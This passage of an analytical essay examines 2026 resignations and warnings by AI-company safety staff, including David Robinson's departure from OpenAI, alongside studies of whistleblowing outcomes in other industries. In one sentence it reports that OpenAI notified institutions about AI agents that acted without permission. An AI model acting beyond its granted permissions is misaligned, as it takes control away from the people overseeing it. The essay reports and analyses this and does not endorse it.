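Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning reached a much larger audience than Sharma's because the timing was better. Opinion polls turned against data centres in February and March, just as Sharma resigned, and by September more than 70 percent of Americans opposed having one built nearby. Voters who were already worried about their electricity bills were more receptive to the claim that the industry was reckless. Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep repeating it. Cascades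 can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right.

Two researchers left the same company seven months apart with similar warnings, and one reached about a hundred times as many people. Sharma could hardly have known that in advance. An employee can make her warning accurate and specific, but she has very little control over how many people it reaches, so it is hard for her to work out whether speaking is worth the sacrifice.

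Opponents of data centres changed decisions without a famous resignation. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Local officials can refuse a building permit, but no official has comparable power over how fast companies train new models.

### David Robinson and the cancelled launch

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped write the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his objection to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thought this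 guaranteed regular failures, which would get bigger as the models became more capable.

He called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations and airports, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thought new laws alone would not be enough, because the problem was the companies' culture.

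Robinson's criticism is more useful than a bare forecast because a reader can look up how a nuclear plant reviews a change to its equipment and ask whether OpenAI does anything similar. Robinson also spoke from direct experience of a dozen launches. But an outsider can't easily test the claim that OpenAI's culture is broken, and no single decision by the company would fix a broken culture.

The essay led to a long interview with the columnist Ezra Klein, which Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) discusses. It also drew some cynicism. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, collects replies from people who said that anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. One suspected that such people find their moral compass once they are rich. The request for disclosure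 is fair because a rich person gives up less to deliver a warning, although that doesn't make the warning false.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin reports that earlier that week the company had shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about AI agents that had acted without permission.

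These are real decisions, unlike most of what followed the other resignations, but Robinson's essay came out after the launch was cancelled, so it can't have caused the cancellation. His resignation or his arguments inside the company might have contributed, though no report says so. The reported cause is a failed test, which means employees designed and ran the test and passed on a result their managers didn't want. That is evidence for staying to do the kind of work Robinson had just given up.

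It is also unclear whether one departure led to another. Robinson agrees with Coxon that the companies are not careful enough, but that doesn't show that Coxon persuaded him to leave. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's article about Robinson reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

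### Thirty whistleblowers

Most of these people disclosed little or nothing that was secret. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a March 2026 paper by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines whistleblowing in the strict sense, using cases from outside AI. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about it. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives results as a range.

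The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man of about 45 (Coxon was 27) in a middle or senior job at a very large organisation. At least 87 percent had a moral motive, and a third also had a grudge. Money played some part in 27 percent of cases, although few of the whistleblowers could have claimed an official reward. Between 20 and 33 percent were complicit in the wrongdoing. Michael Davis's theory would suggest a higher share, but he defines complicity more broadly, to include anyone whose ordinary work contributed to it.

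Half of them first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. This fits De George's advice to exhaust internal channels first, and suggests that those channels often failed.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
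| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

These figures are bad, but for as many as half of the group, whistleblowing made little difference to their careers or even helped, contrary to the common belief that it always ends a career.

As Beri and Baker note, the study can't show how often whistleblowing works, because it includes only people whose reports exposed something. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out almost everyone who was ignored. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and 100 of them get it fixed. If half of the successes become famous but only one in 90 of the failures does, a list of famous cases will contain 50 successes and 10 failures. Whistleblowing would then appear to work 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

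The bias could also distort the figures on retaliation. Retaliation could look too common because a company that fires and threatens a whistleblower makes a better news story. It could also look too rare, because the list would omit employees whose companies silenced them before anyone heard about the problem.

In at least two-thirds of the study's cases, someone had already blown the whistle on the same organisation, and in at least half, someone did so again later. This suggests that exposing one wrong seldom reforms an organisation. It doesn't prove that the organisations failed to learn, because large ones can commit many separate wrongs.

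### Larger studies from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, 7 percent. Of the employees named in the sources, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. Employees came forward far more often in health care, where the law provides rewards for exposing fraud against the government. The study can't count frauds that employees reported but nobody acted on.

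The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips, according to its own figures, which Beri and Baker quote. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many tips lead nowhere, because many of the awards were for tips from earlier years and the commission pays only when a tip leads to large penalties, so a useful report may earn nothing. Still, an employee who sends a regulator a vague suspicion can expect to hear very little back.

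Reports that stay inside a company leave fewer traces, but *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines more than a million records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for American public companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more often later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements and fines. Managers may have fixed problems before they grew, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Either way, having hardly any internal complaints is not a sign that a company is doing well.

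These studies are all mainly about conduct that breaks an existing rule, such as fraud, which investigators understand and have powers to punish. The results are therefore a fair guide for Hanna, whose company skipped a biology test it had promised to run, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the prospects of someone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

### When exit, voice and disclosure have worked

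Disclosure has produced the clearest success at an AI company. When Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, the company abandoned its threat to take back former employees' shares within days. Readers could see the documents, the practice was hard to defend in public, and OpenAI could end it at little expense. Hanna's test logs have the same advantages. A disclosure about something that brings in most of a company's revenue would meet much stronger resistance, as Hitzig's objection to advertising did.

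Voice, or pushing for change from inside, seems to work best before a decision and against one identifiable project that the company can do without. The Maven protesters targeted an expiring contract, and the reviewers who apparently stopped Google's drone-swarm bid were assessing a specific proposal. Turner also targeted a specific contract and organised support for months, but the government was prepared to punish companies for refusing. A well-run campaign can still fail if the other side can impose a bigger loss on the company.

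Threats to resign have worked best when many employees made them together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they would leave unless he returned. He was back within days. They weren't protesting about safety, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so leaving would have been fairly easy. The episode still shows how much power the staff of an AI company have when nearly all of them want the same thing. This is hard to repeat because, as Turner saw, if a group's members doubt one another, managers can offer a few of them enormous bonuses to stay, and the rest lose heart. That was one reason he preferred to rely on a single person whom Google couldn't replace.

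Simply resigning and explaining why has a weaker record. Such a resignation is more likely to have an effect when colleagues who stay confirm the account, as Coxon's did, and when politicians are already looking for a reason to act. It can also help the next person to speak. But none of the public resignations of 2026 described here has yet clearly caused a company to delay or cancel a model. That matters for someone who resigns to prevent harm, rather than because she thinks the work is wrong. She would improve her chances by first asking which decision she wants changed, who could change it, and whether that person would listen to her more before she leaves or after.
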